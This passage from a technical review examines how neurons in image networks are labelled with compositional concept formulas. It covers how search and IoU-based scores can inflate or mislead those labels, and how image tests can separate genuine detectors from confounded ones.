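Labels that combine several concepts almost always have a higher IoU than single-concept labels. A combination can describe a unit that no single word fits, so part of the improvement is real. However, the search chooses labels by the same score that researchers then report, which makes some of the increase automatic.

### How the search builds a label

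*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) extended Network Dissection by letting a label join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The operators apply to each pixel. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either annotation, "bed AND bedroom" covers only pixels with both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers water pixels that aren't also annotated as blue. The rest of the method is the same.

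The 1,105 concepts that Mu and Andreas used can form about 12 billion three-concept labels, too many to try. They therefore used beam search, which follows up only the best candidates at each step. It first scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of those to every other concept with each operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the label reaches a maximum length. Labels grow from left to right, and the search never changes an earlier choice.

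"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labelled all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using ADE20K images. The mean IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for labels of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Longer labels added little. If the label and the activation mask cover equal areas, the average share of the mask inside the label rises from 11% to only 18%.

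These are some of the units, with the interpretations that Mu and Andreas gave them:

| Unit | Best single concept | IoU | Label of up to three concepts | IoU | IoU with up to ten | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | 0.049 | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.121 | 0.169 | sports fields |
| 7 | vineyard | 0.057 | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field | 0.127 | 0.133 | fields of plants |
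| 19 | bakery shop | 0.144 | (bakery shop OR case) AND NOT supermarket | 0.173 | 0.188 | display cases |
| 5 | shelf | 0.033 | slum OR toilet OR pantry | 0.062 | 0.074 | debris |
| 21 | bookcase | 0.063 | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.098 | 0.116 | unrelated |
| 16 | ice skating rink | 0.031 | ice skating rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym | 0.064 | 0.112 | unrelated |

The method is most useful for unit 106. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", which is much too narrow. The ten-concept label adds pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and several other playing surfaces, and excludes football fields and railings. No single concept in the label is the right name for the unit, but a reader can infer one from the whole list. Even so, the label's IoU is only 0.169. If the mask and the label cover equal areas, about 71% of the mask lies outside the label.

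The table also shows that the size of the improvement doesn't separate good labels from poor ones. IoU more than triples for both unit 106 and unit 16, but unit 16's ten-concept label combines sports halls with windmills, fire escapes and a subway corridor. Unit 5's three-concept label doesn't include "shelf", its single-concept label.

### Meaningful combinations and unrelated ones

A label with AND NOT can show that a unit depends on context. Unit 483 has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A one-word label such as "water" would omit this restriction. Nearly every pixel in Broden has a colour label, so the dataset contains plenty of blue water, and adding "AND NOT blue" can raise the IoU only if the unit fires much less on blue water than on other water. Mu and Andreas also checked this reading by editing an image. Unit 19 seems similar, firing more on display cases in bakeries than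 on those in supermarkets.

OR can have the opposite effect, putting responses with nothing obvious in common under one label. Mu and Andreas inspected the ten-concept labels of 128 random units by hand and sorted them like this:

| Type of label | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related words for one visual idea | 50 (39%) | towers, or bathrooms |
| Unrelated words with a shared visual feature | 28 (22%) | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
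| A concept with an exclusion | 10 (8%) | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 (31%) | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

Mu and Andreas count the first three types, 69% of the sample, as meaningful. The 22% in the second row are an odd kind of success. For example, they think the unit labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no annotation. If so, every word in the label is confounded, because the unit doesn't respond to cradles or buses as such. The label is then useful only if a person notices what the three concepts have in common.

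This also makes the distinction between the second row and the last one uncertain. Unit 21 counts as a mixture of bookcases and fire stations, but its ten-concept label includes "garage door". Fire stations have large panelled doors, which look rather like sets of shelves, so the unit may respond to stacked horizontal bands in both. The label can't show whether the unit learned two concepts or one feature they share, because OR only lists the places where a unit fires.

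### Why longer labels score higher

A search that allows up to ten concepts also includes every shorter label it has found, so raising the limit can't lower the best score. Makinwa and colleagues objected to grading labels by IoU for this reason.

A little algebra shows how low the bar is for an extra concept. Suppose a label shares $I$ pixels with the mask, and $U$ pixels belong to the label, the mask or both. Adding a concept with OR brings in $i$ new pixels inside the mask and $e$ outside it. The pixels inside the mask were already part of the union, so the new score is

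$$IoU_{new} = \frac{I + i}{U + e}$$

The new score is higher than the old one, $I/U$, whenever $i/e$ is greater than $I/U$. For a label with an IoU of 0.05, the new concept needs just over one pixel inside the mask for every 20 outside it, so the unit can be inactive on about 95% of the area that the concept adds and the label still counts as improved.

A concept unrelated to the unit would fall well short of this threshold. The mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, so an unrelated concept would add about one pixel inside the mask for every 199 outside it. To pass, a new concept must do about ten times better than that. But the search picks the best of more than 1,000 concepts, and a unit that responds to a simple feature will fire on many objects far more often than chance.

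AND and AND NOT remove pixels from the label instead of adding them. If a clause removes $i$ pixels inside the mask and $e$ outside it, the score becomes $(I - i)/(U - e)$, which is higher whenever $i/e$ is less than the current IoU. Excluding any area where the unit never fires therefore raises the score, however small the area is. This may explain the long strings of exclusions in some of the ten-concept labels. For unit 30, adding "NOT door", "NOT curtain" and "NOT armchair" raised the IoU from 0.088 to 0.089, which is not evidence that the unit has anything to do with armchairs.

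A higher IoU also need not mean that the label explains more of the unit's behavior. In the ResNet18 that La Rosa and colleagues examined, using three concepts per label instead of one raised mean IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but mean activation coverage only from 0.14 to 0.15. They attribute the higher IoU to the "degenerate effect" of lengthening the formula.

Averages can behave like this because IoU is low whenever either coverage is low. Suppose that half of the units have an activation coverage of 25% and a concept coverage of 5%, and the other half have the reverse. Every unit then has an IoU of 0.043. New labels that gave every unit 15% on both would leave the two averages unchanged but almost double the IoU, to 0.081. Something like this probably happened in the ResNet18, since the standard deviation of activation coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.10 and that of concept coverage from 0.15 to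 0.10. The search seems to have brought the size of many labels closer to that of the mask, enlarging small concepts with OR and trimming large ones with AND and AND NOT.

Longer labels also make units look more distinct. When Mu and Andreas used single-concept labels, only 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit, and 15 units shared "pool table". With three concepts, 97% of the labels were unique, which they take as evidence that units are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop" count as different labels, so two units that respond to the same thing in bathrooms could easily get different labels.

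### Counting images instead of pixels

The alternative that Makinwa and colleagues proposed, Detection Accuracy, is a concept coverage that counts images. It takes all the images that contain the label and asks in what share of them the unit's mask overlaps the label at all:

$$DetAcc = \frac{\text{images where the mask and the label overlap}}{\text{images that contain the label}}$$

(La Rosa and colleagues later used the same name for concept coverage counted in pixels, and called the image version "samples coverage", so the figures in the two papers aren't comparable.)

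They compared Network Dissection's single concepts with labels of up to three concepts in four networks. The table gives the share of units for which each kind of label scored higher:

| Network | Three concepts, by IoU | Three concepts, by Detection Accuracy | Single concept, by Detection Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
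| DenseNet-161 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The first column is close to 100% because the search maximised that score. The longer label has no consistent advantage in the other two columns, which use a score the search didn't maximise. It usually does better in AlexNet, but it does slightly worse in the other three networks.

However, Detection Accuracy is itself biased against labels joined with OR. Suppose a unit fires on 80 of 100 images of bullrings and on 120 of 200 images of pitches, with no image containing both. The label "bullring" scores 80%, and "bullring OR pitch" scores 200/300, or 67%. The second label scores lower even though it accounts for the unit's activity in 200 images instead of 80. Most of the three-concept labels use OR, so a lower score often means only that the added concept activates the unit less reliably than the first.

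More seriously, the measure does not count what the unit does where the label doesn't apply. A unit whose mask put one small patch in every photograph would score 100% for every scene label, much as Dalal and colleagues' unit 43 had all four of its labels "confirmed". This flaw also favors single concepts in the comparison, because most of Network Dissection's labels for the ResNet are scenes.

Makinwa and colleagues' main argument for Detection Accuracy is that it correlates with the network's performance. Mu and Andreas had found that the ResNet-18 was more accurate on images that activated units with high-IoU labels (a correlation of 0.31), and that this correlation grew with the length of the labels. Makinwa and colleagues found a stronger correlation with Detection Accuracy (0.36 for single concepts, on images that either activated the unit or contained its label), but it became weaker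 as labels grew longer. Neither result is much evidence that the labels are right, because a network trained on scenes would tend both to classify distinctive scenes well and to have units that fire on them consistently.

When Makinwa and colleagues used Detection Accuracy to choose labels from the beam, 438 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 got a label with only one concept, and the correlations with the network's accuracy fell. They conclude that the measure is better for evaluating labels than for finding them. Using it only to decide when to stop adding concepts worked better, and left 245 units with one concept. They judged by hand that, for 179 of these units, the single concept summed up the longer label.

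### Better labels that beam search misses

Beam search keeps only a few candidates at each step, so it can discard a partial label that could be extended into the best one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) describe a search that is guaranteed to find the three-concept label with the highest IoU. For every partial label, it uses the counts of pixels with one annotation and with several to calculate the highest IoU that any extension could reach and the minimum that one is guaranteed to reach. If a partial label's highest possible IoU is below another's guaranteed minimum, the search drops the first label and all its extensions. On Broden, this takes about 96 minutes per ResNet unit, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

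Beam search with five candidates per step often returned a different label from the optimal search:

| Network | Units with a different label | Mean IoU of those units, beam search | Mean IoU of those units, optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

These results are for Broden, where annotations frequently overlap. The percentages slightly overstate the problem, because La Rosa and Gilpin count some labels as non-optimal that have the same IoU as the optimal one and differ only in how they connect the concepts. If those are excluded, beam search missed a higher-scoring label for about 7% of units in the ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in the DenseNet. The gains are also tiny, and the affected units in the DenseNet are on average close to the 0.04 cut-off, below which La Rosa and Gilpin say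 optimality isn't of interest.

The change in wording can be much larger than the change in score. These are three of the ResNet18 units:

| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
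| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

Mu and Andreas had found the same three concepts for unit 30 and read them as porches, but the optimal label includes a dining-room table, which makes that interpretation less convincing. The beam-search label for unit 39 seems to describe a bedding detector, while the optimal label looks like a mixture. Anyone sorting units into meaningful and unrelated ones would probably classify this unit differently depending on which label they saw, even though the labels differ by only 0.003 in IoU. The 31% figure for unrelated mixtures therefore depends on the search as well as on the judgement of the people reading the labels.

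For unit 41, the scores of "rubble" and "pink mountain" differ by only 0.0004, so a slightly different set of photographs could easily reverse their order. The optimal search guarantees the highest score on the probing dataset, but not that such a small difference is meaningful.

### Clauses that no image can test

A different problem with one of the tied labels is that it covers a case missing from the dataset. Beam search labelled the unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit responds to ball pits and flowers except in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the exclusion only removes flowers, and nobody knows how the unit would respond to a ball pit there.

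The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". Write $B$, $F$ and $D$ for the sets of pixels labelled ball pit, flower and dining room. Because $B$ and $D$ have no pixels in common,

$$(B \cup F) \setminus D = B \cup (F \setminus D)$$

Both labels cover the same pixels, so they have the same IoU and coverages. But they lead to different predictions about a ball pit in a dining room. La Rosa and Gilpin call the relevant part of the first label "unverified" and attribute this to beam search, which had already joined "ball pit" and "flower" and could not separate them later.

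Their search discards an AND NOT clause if the excluded concept never overlaps with anything in the label, as in "cat AND NOT dog" when no pixel is both. That rule doesn't discard the clause in the ball-pit label, because some flowers are in dining rooms. A stricter check would apply the exclusion to each concept separately and count the pixels it removes. If the count is zero, the clause is untested for that concept, and if it is very small, the clause may be based on one or two photographs in which the unit happened not to fire.

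Many combinations of objects and scenes are missing from ADE20K, because it has hundreds of scene types and most objects appear in only a few of them. The exclusion of blue water is much better supported than the exclusion of ball pits in dining rooms, but both use the same operator and the score doesn't reflect the difference.

### A better fit with the wrong meaning

A formula with a higher IoU describes more accurately where a unit fires on the probing images. It is better evidence of what the unit encodes only if its clauses have been tested on images that could have contradicted them. IoU doesn't measure whether they have, so even a formula that fits much better can still be confounded by co-occurring concepts.

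In the invented street dataset, with "wheel" missing from the vocabulary, the unit fires on 5,000 pixels and its best single label is "car", with an IoU of 0.12. Suppose the 4,000 black pixels in the mask are all on cars, and that cars contain 8,000 black pixels in total, including tyres and dark paintwork. The label "car AND black" then has an IoU of 4,000/9,000, or 0.44, which is more than three times the IoU of "car". Activation coverage is also high, at 80%. But most readers would conclude from this label that the unit detects black cars, when it detects wheels.

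The longer label still helps here because it narrows down the location. A careful reader might look at the black parts of cars and notice the tyres. The label also makes a more specific prediction than "car" does, so it is easier to prove wrong. If the unit detected black cars, it should fire on the door of a black car whose wheels are out of the picture, but not on the pale wheels of a white car. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

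## Which scores reveal that a label is wrong?

The label "car AND black" had a high IoU and a high activation coverage, although the unit in that example detects wheels. Researchers have proposed many other scores, and one of them might have revealed the mistake. Some reliably reveal labels that are too broad or too narrow. But a score can only rank the labels on the list, so when the right concept is missing, one that often occurs with it can still score highest.

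### Two lists of numbers

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, showed that almost every published way of evaluating unit labels compares two vectors. One vector, $a$, holds the unit's activation on every input (an image, a pixel or, in a language model, a fragment of text). The other, $c$, records whether the concept is present in each input. They fitted 19 earlier evaluations into their framework, NeuronEval. The evaluations differ in the formula that compares the vectors, the source of the concept labels, whether the inputs are whole images or pixels, and the probing dataset.

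The limit described earlier for overlap scores therefore applies to all of these formulas, and none can separate concepts with identical annotations.

These formulas include activation coverage and concept coverage. Oikarinen and colleagues call them "recall" and "precision" respectively, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation. Researchers who treat the unit as a classifier for the concept swap the two names. Oikarinen and the same two colleagues did so later in 2025, so it's worth checking the formula before comparing figures from different papers.

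Finding the best unit for each concept can also produce different matches from finding the best concept for each unit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) show this for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations through a large set of rarely active units. For example, a unit could be a network's best detector of airplanes and still fit "sky" better than "airplane".

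An example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows why neither kind of coverage is enough alone. Six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit fires on the three pets.

| Label | Activation coverage | Concept coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 0.5 |

Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label. Activation coverage ties it with "animal", and concept coverage ties it with "dog" and "cat".

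### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests of the scores. Each test corrupts a label assumed to be correct, which should lower a usable score.

For the missing-labels test, they delete each positive concept label with probability 1/2, which imitates a label that is too narrow. For the extra-labels test, they imitate one that is too broad. If $|c|$ of the $n$ inputs contain the concept, they add the concept to each of the others with probability

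$$\frac{|c|}{n - |c|}$$

This doubles the number of positive labels on average. If $c^{\pm}$ is the damaged vector and $s$ the score, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the change is

$$\Delta s = \mathbb{E}\left[s(a, c^{\pm}) - s(a, c)\right]$$

A score succeeds on a unit if it falls by more than 0.001. Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on eight sets of units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to succeed in each test on an average of more than 90% of the real units and more than 90% of the simulated units.

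Only five of the 18 scores passed. They were correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two coverages. It equals $2\,IoU/(1 + IoU)$, so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC summarises how one coverage changes with the other as the threshold moves. Two more scores had mixed results, and the other 11 failed. These are the results on real units for some of them:

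| Score | Missing labels detected | Extra labels detected |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Activation coverage | 98.7% | 0% |
| Concept coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as a classifier | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | 87.8% | 60.3% |

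The 0% for activation coverage follows from its formula. The score is the share of strong activations that lie on the concept, and adding labels can't lower that share. Judging a label only by the most activating images also measures activation coverage, so it can't reject a label for being too broad. This applies to the 2017 rating study and to the top-image precision that Gale and colleagues used.

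Several other measures from earlier sections have the opposite weakness. Makinwa and colleagues' Detection Accuracy measures concept coverage, as does the rule that "confirmed" a label if the unit fired on 80% of its target images. The balanced accuracy reported for the airplane unit also fails the missing-labels test. Maximum informedness is twice that balanced accuracy, minus one, so it should fail too.

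### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the failing scores work well for common concepts. Suppose a unit matches its concept perfectly and the concept appears in a share $\gamma$ of the inputs. Doubling the labels makes the unit and the label disagree on a share $\gamma$ of the inputs, so accuracy falls by $\gamma$. This drop is easy to notice if the concept appears in one image in ten, but not if it appears in one in a thousand, because the unit and the label still agree on 99.9% of images. IoU excludes images that have neither the label nor an activation, so it falls by half in both cases.

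Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues show the same pattern in other scores:

| Score | Fall when the concept is in 10% of inputs | Fall when it is in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.147 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs only | 0.029 | 0.0002 |

Researchers who label units in language models often use the method in the last row. The version tested here used a sample of 50 inputs, half from the unit's top 0.2% and half drawn at random from the whole dataset. If a concept appears in one input per thousand, the 25 random inputs will usually contain no examples of it, even after the number of inputs labeled with the concept is doubled. The method therefore behaves much like activation coverage.

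Many studies look only at the top images because calculating a correlation requires a concept label for every image in the probing dataset, which would cost about $600 per unit and label with three paid raters. Rater errors are also a serious problem for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues measured an error rate of 13% in crowdsourced ratings. If 10 images out of 10,000 contained a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others.

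They showed raters mostly the images that matter most for the correlation, using SigLIP's guesses about where the concept appears to choose them. They then reweighted the answers to correct for the uneven sampling, which the top-and-random method doesn't do, and combined the ratings with Bayes' rule, so that one vote for an unlikely concept counted for little. Together these steps cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

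### Units whose function is known

The output units of a classifier offer a more direct test, because training assigns each one a class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored each of these units against every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the incorrect ones. They also included the concept outputs of a bottleneck model and a set of linear classifiers trained to recognise concepts. According to their project page, the total was over a million pairs. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0, correlation averaged 0.877, cosine similarity 0.867, AUPRC 0.841, IoU and F1 both 0.814, concept coverage 0.804, and activation coverage 0.672.

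These averages don't show how much a score's performance depends on the candidate labels. For an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, activation coverage and IoU both scored 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues then added 400 broader categories, both as units and as labels. Activation coverage fell to 0.083, while IoU fell to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. A poor score can evidently look excellent when the candidates include no broader labels.

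Identifying the correct labels was harder for a model that predicts 112 attributes of birds. Correlation scored 0.888 and IoU 0.639, even though the list of candidate labels included the correct one for every unit. One likely reason is that attributes such as wing colour and back colour tend to occur together. Another is that IoU requires a cut-off between "active" and "inactive", and the same cut-off can't suit both common and rare attributes. The second reason would explain why correlation, which uses the full range of activations, did better.

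Correlation therefore looks like the best single score, at least for whole images. Cosine similarity is close behind, but its serious flaw is that adding a constant to every activation can change its result, even though the constant has no functional importance. In the bird model, adding 1 reduced the result from 0.90 to 0.04. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this ranking for hidden units, which may differ systematically from output units.

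### What a pass proves

Nobody knows the correct label of a hidden unit, so Oikarinen and colleagues assumed it was the one with the highest IoU for the top 0.5% of activations, which is Network Dissection's own criterion applied to whole images. IoU then passed both tests on all 2,048 hidden units from a ResNet-50. This result shows that corrupting the winning label lowers its IoU, but not that the label was correct.

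A wrong label can pass just as easily. Deleting labels at random always lowers the expected IoU, unless it is already zero. Random additions lower the score of almost any label with an IoU above 0.005, by the condition given earlier for adding a concept with OR.

The invented street dataset makes this concrete. Its unit fires on 5,000 pixels, nearly all of them on car wheels:

| Label | IoU | With half the labels deleted | With the labels doubled |
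|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.692 | 0.391 | 0.360 |
| Car | 0.119 | 0.106 | 0.060 |
| Street | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.025 |

IoU falls by more than 0.001 in every case, so it passes both tests on all three labels. If "wheel" isn't among the candidates, "car" comes first. The other four passing scores would also be higher for "car" than for "street" (the correlations are 0.33 for "car" and 0.21 for "street"), so switching from IoU to a better score wouldn't help.

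The table also shows that IoU barely changes when labels are missing from a concept much larger than the mask. Deleting half of the "street" labels removes half of the overlap but also nearly half of the union. This may explain IoU's one poor result on real units, a 56.8% detection rate for missing labels on the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The same problem would affect Network Dissection's scene labels, which are large by design.

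Random damage is also a poor imitation of a co-occurring concept. If a unit fires exactly where its true concept appears, and another label covers all those inputs plus a further fraction $p$, its IoU is

$$IoU = \frac{1}{1 + p}$$

Doubling the labels means $p = 1$, so IoU drops to 0.5. But a companion that always appears with the true concept, and rarely without it, might have a $p$ of 0.02 and an IoU of 0.98. The true concept would score only 0.02 higher if it were on the list, and if it weren't, the companion would look like an almost perfect match.

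Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether realistic errors behave like random ones. They replaced each ImageNet class with the next broader category in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and IoU detected the change for 99.8% of units. When they replaced broader categories with their largest subcategory, the figure was 91.6%. This is good evidence that the tests apply to labels like "animal" for a dog unit. However, a broader category includes every example of the narrower one by definition, whereas how often streets and wheels appear together depends on the photographs.

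Oikarinen and colleagues argue that spurious correlations are a case of labels that are too broad, since the concept often appears without activating the unit. This is right when the probing dataset has plenty of images with only the companion concept. In the cases that cause the most trouble, it has few or none, so there are few or no extra labels to lower the score. They describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

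### Statistical guarantees for a label

Later work estimates how much a label depends on which images happened to be in the dataset. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the difference between a measured score and the score on unlimited images of the same kind. For $K$ candidate labels, all the measured IoUs are within

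$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of their true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $m$ is the number of images that activate the unit, contain the concept or both, so it varies with the concept. The winning label's true score is then at most $2r$ below that of the best candidate.

With 1,197 candidates, 95% confidence and 1,000 relevant images, the error limit $r$ is 0.073, nearly twice Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Unit 383's label "bed" beat "curtain" by only 0.005. Guaranteeing a lead that small would take about 860,000 relevant images for each concept, and Broden has 63,305 images in total. These are worst-case limits, and the usual error is probably much smaller. Counting pixels instead of images wouldn't help, because the formula assumes independent observations and neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

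Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check that works with any labelling method. They draw 100 new datasets from the original one by picking images at random with replacement, and label the unit on each. They then collect the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the 100 runs, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. Across three networks, the most frequent label won this share of the runs on average:

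| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% |

In ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional design from 2022, accounting for 90% of the runs took about seven Network Dissection labels per unit, so a single label for one of these units is close to arbitrary. In the ViT, which processes an image as a grid of patches, one or two labels were usually enough.

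Yan and colleagues prove that the set contains the right concept with a given probability, but the proof assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score leads the others by some margin. The exact probability also calls for caution, because the guarantee as printed gets weaker as the set of labels grows. This must be a slip, since a larger set can't be less likely to contain the right concept. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same photographs.

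The guarantee doesn't cover the most worrying errors, because its assumptions exclude them. Yan and colleagues motivate their work with a chest X-ray model in which a unit labelled "lung opacity" actually responds to markings specific to one hospital. If nobody put hospital markings on the list of concepts, the guarantee doesn't apply. Resampling wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the markings and the opacity appear together in the original X-rays, they will appear together in every new sample, and the unit could be labelled "lung opacity" in all 100 runs.

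Significance tests have the same limitation. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labels 64 units with the method that Dalal and colleagues used. For 29 of the 32 labels that passed the 80% rule, the unit also activated significantly more strongly on images of the labelled concept than on other images. One unit labelled "snowy mountain" fired on 95% of target images and 53% of the others. A significant difference makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a unit that responded to snow, or to pale jagged shapes, would also pass the test.

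Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, correct for the number of comparisons, since trying many labels can produce matches by chance. They examined TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and used diagnostic codes from hospital records as concepts. For each unit and code, they measured how much information the unit's activation carries about the code, how this compares with other units, and how strongly the unit favours that code over the others. The best pair of unit and code was statistically significant in two of four prediction tasks.

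In one of those tasks, predicting hospitalisation, the best match was between a unit and the code for transport accidents (p = 0.006 after correction). Among patients with that code, the inputs most closely related to the unit's activation were recent hospital stays, oxygen saturation and the urgency score that staff assign on arrival. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the unit may encode signs of a chest injury from an accident. It may equally respond to any urgent patient with low oxygen, with accidents being common among such patients. Their test assumes that the scores for different codes are independent, so it doesn't account for related codes.

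## Which image tests separate a genuine detector from a confounded one?

Researchers need four kinds of image to tell a genuine detector from a confounded one: the concept with its companion, the concept alone, the companion alone, and neither. Images that show only one of the two are the informative ones, and most datasets have few of them. Researchers can search for more, or make them by masking, editing or generating images.

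### The two-by-two comparison

Suppose Network Dissection labels a unit "airplane", and most airplanes in the probing dataset are in the sky. These are invented mean activations for four units that could all have earned that label:

| Unit | Airplane and sky | Airplane, no sky | Sky, no airplane | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine airplane detector | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Sky detector | 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
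| Unit that needs both | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Unit that responds to either | 10 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Suppose that sky appears in 95% of airplane photographs and 20% of other photographs. All four units then average above 9.5 on airplane photographs and below 3 on the rest, so comparing the two averages would seem to confirm the label for all four. The genuine detector and the unit that needs both an airplane and sky are especially hard to tell apart, because the first averages 9.95 on airplane photographs and 1 on others, while the second averages 9.6 and 1.2.

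The four groups separate these units easily. Write $a_{AS}$ for the mean activation on images with both airplane and sky, $a_A$ and $a_S$ for images with only one of them, and $a_0$ for images with neither. The effect of an airplane without sky is $a_A - a_0$, which is 8 for the genuine detector and 0 for the sky detector. The effect of sky without an airplane is $a_S - a_0$, which is 0 and 8. A third quantity, the interaction, measures how much more an airplane matters when there is sky:

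$$(a_{AS} - a_S) - (a_A - a_0)$$

This is 7 for the unit that needs both an airplane and sky, and only 1 for the genuine detector. An accurate label for the unit that needs both would be "airplane in the sky" rather than "airplane". For the unit that responds to either, "airplane" is a partial fit.

A mean activation of 9 on images of airplanes without sky could come from a unit that gives 18 on half of them and 0 on the other half, perhaps because it responds only to propellers. The share of images in each group that strongly activate the unit is therefore worth recording alongside the mean.

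The comparison also tests only one companion concept at a time. Images of airplanes without sky still contain some other background, such as tarmac. If the unit responds to tarmac, photographs of parked airplanes will make it look like a genuine airplane detector. Testing sky and tarmac together takes eight groups of images instead of four, and each further companion doubles the number.

### Photographs that break the usual pairing

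The simplest way to fill the groups is to look for photographs that show one concept without the other, such as an airplane in a museum or an empty sky. These images are unaltered, so the results apply directly to the kind of photograph the network normally processes.

The airplane unit from *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* shows why the pairing matters. The unit is in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The network's training data had no airplane labels, although five of its scene classes involve aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway). Bau and colleagues tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. They plotted the unit's peak activation for 2,000 random photographs, 1,000 of airliners and warplanes and 1,000 of other objects. A threshold of 23.4 on this peak gives the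 balanced accuracy of 85.6% reported earlier.

This rules out that the label only worked on the scene photographs used to choose it, but the unit could still be detecting sky rather than airplanes. The paper describes sampling images at random, not matching their backgrounds. People usually photograph airplanes against the sky, while many of ImageNet's other classes are animals and household objects. Suppose sky appears in 90% of the airplane photographs and 20% of the others. A pure sky detector would then correctly classify 90% of the airplane photographs and 80% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 85%.

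The unit's IoU of 0.09 for "airplane" is some evidence against a pure sky detector, because at least 9% of its mask must lie on airplanes, which surely cover a far smaller share of the scene photographs. The higher score for "airplane" than for "sky" is little evidence against one, because the 2020 version of the method uses only the top 1% of activations. If sky covered more than about 11% of the pixels, it couldn't have reached 0.09 even if every strong activation lay on it. A unit that detects pale objects against the sky, or one that responds only to airplane and sky together, would fit all of the published results.

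ImageNet contains images for a better test. Its classes include airships, balloons, parachutes and several birds of prey, many of which people photograph against the sky. If the airplane unit stayed below its threshold on these images, sky would be an unlikely explanation for its response to airplanes. The test also needs images of airplanes without sky. Airliners inside hangars would qualify, but airplanes in museums would be better because hangars are one of the network's scene classes and the unit might be responding to the hangar.

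The test's main weakness is that there may be too few exceptions. If activations within a group have a standard deviation of 5, the standard error of the group's mean is $5/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ photographs, or about 0.7 for 50 and 2.2 for five. Heidemann and colleagues had this problem with traffic signs. Exceptions also tend to be unusual in other ways. An airplane photographed without any sky is probably indoors, cropped or very close, and any of these could cause a low activation.

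### Hiding everything except the labelled region

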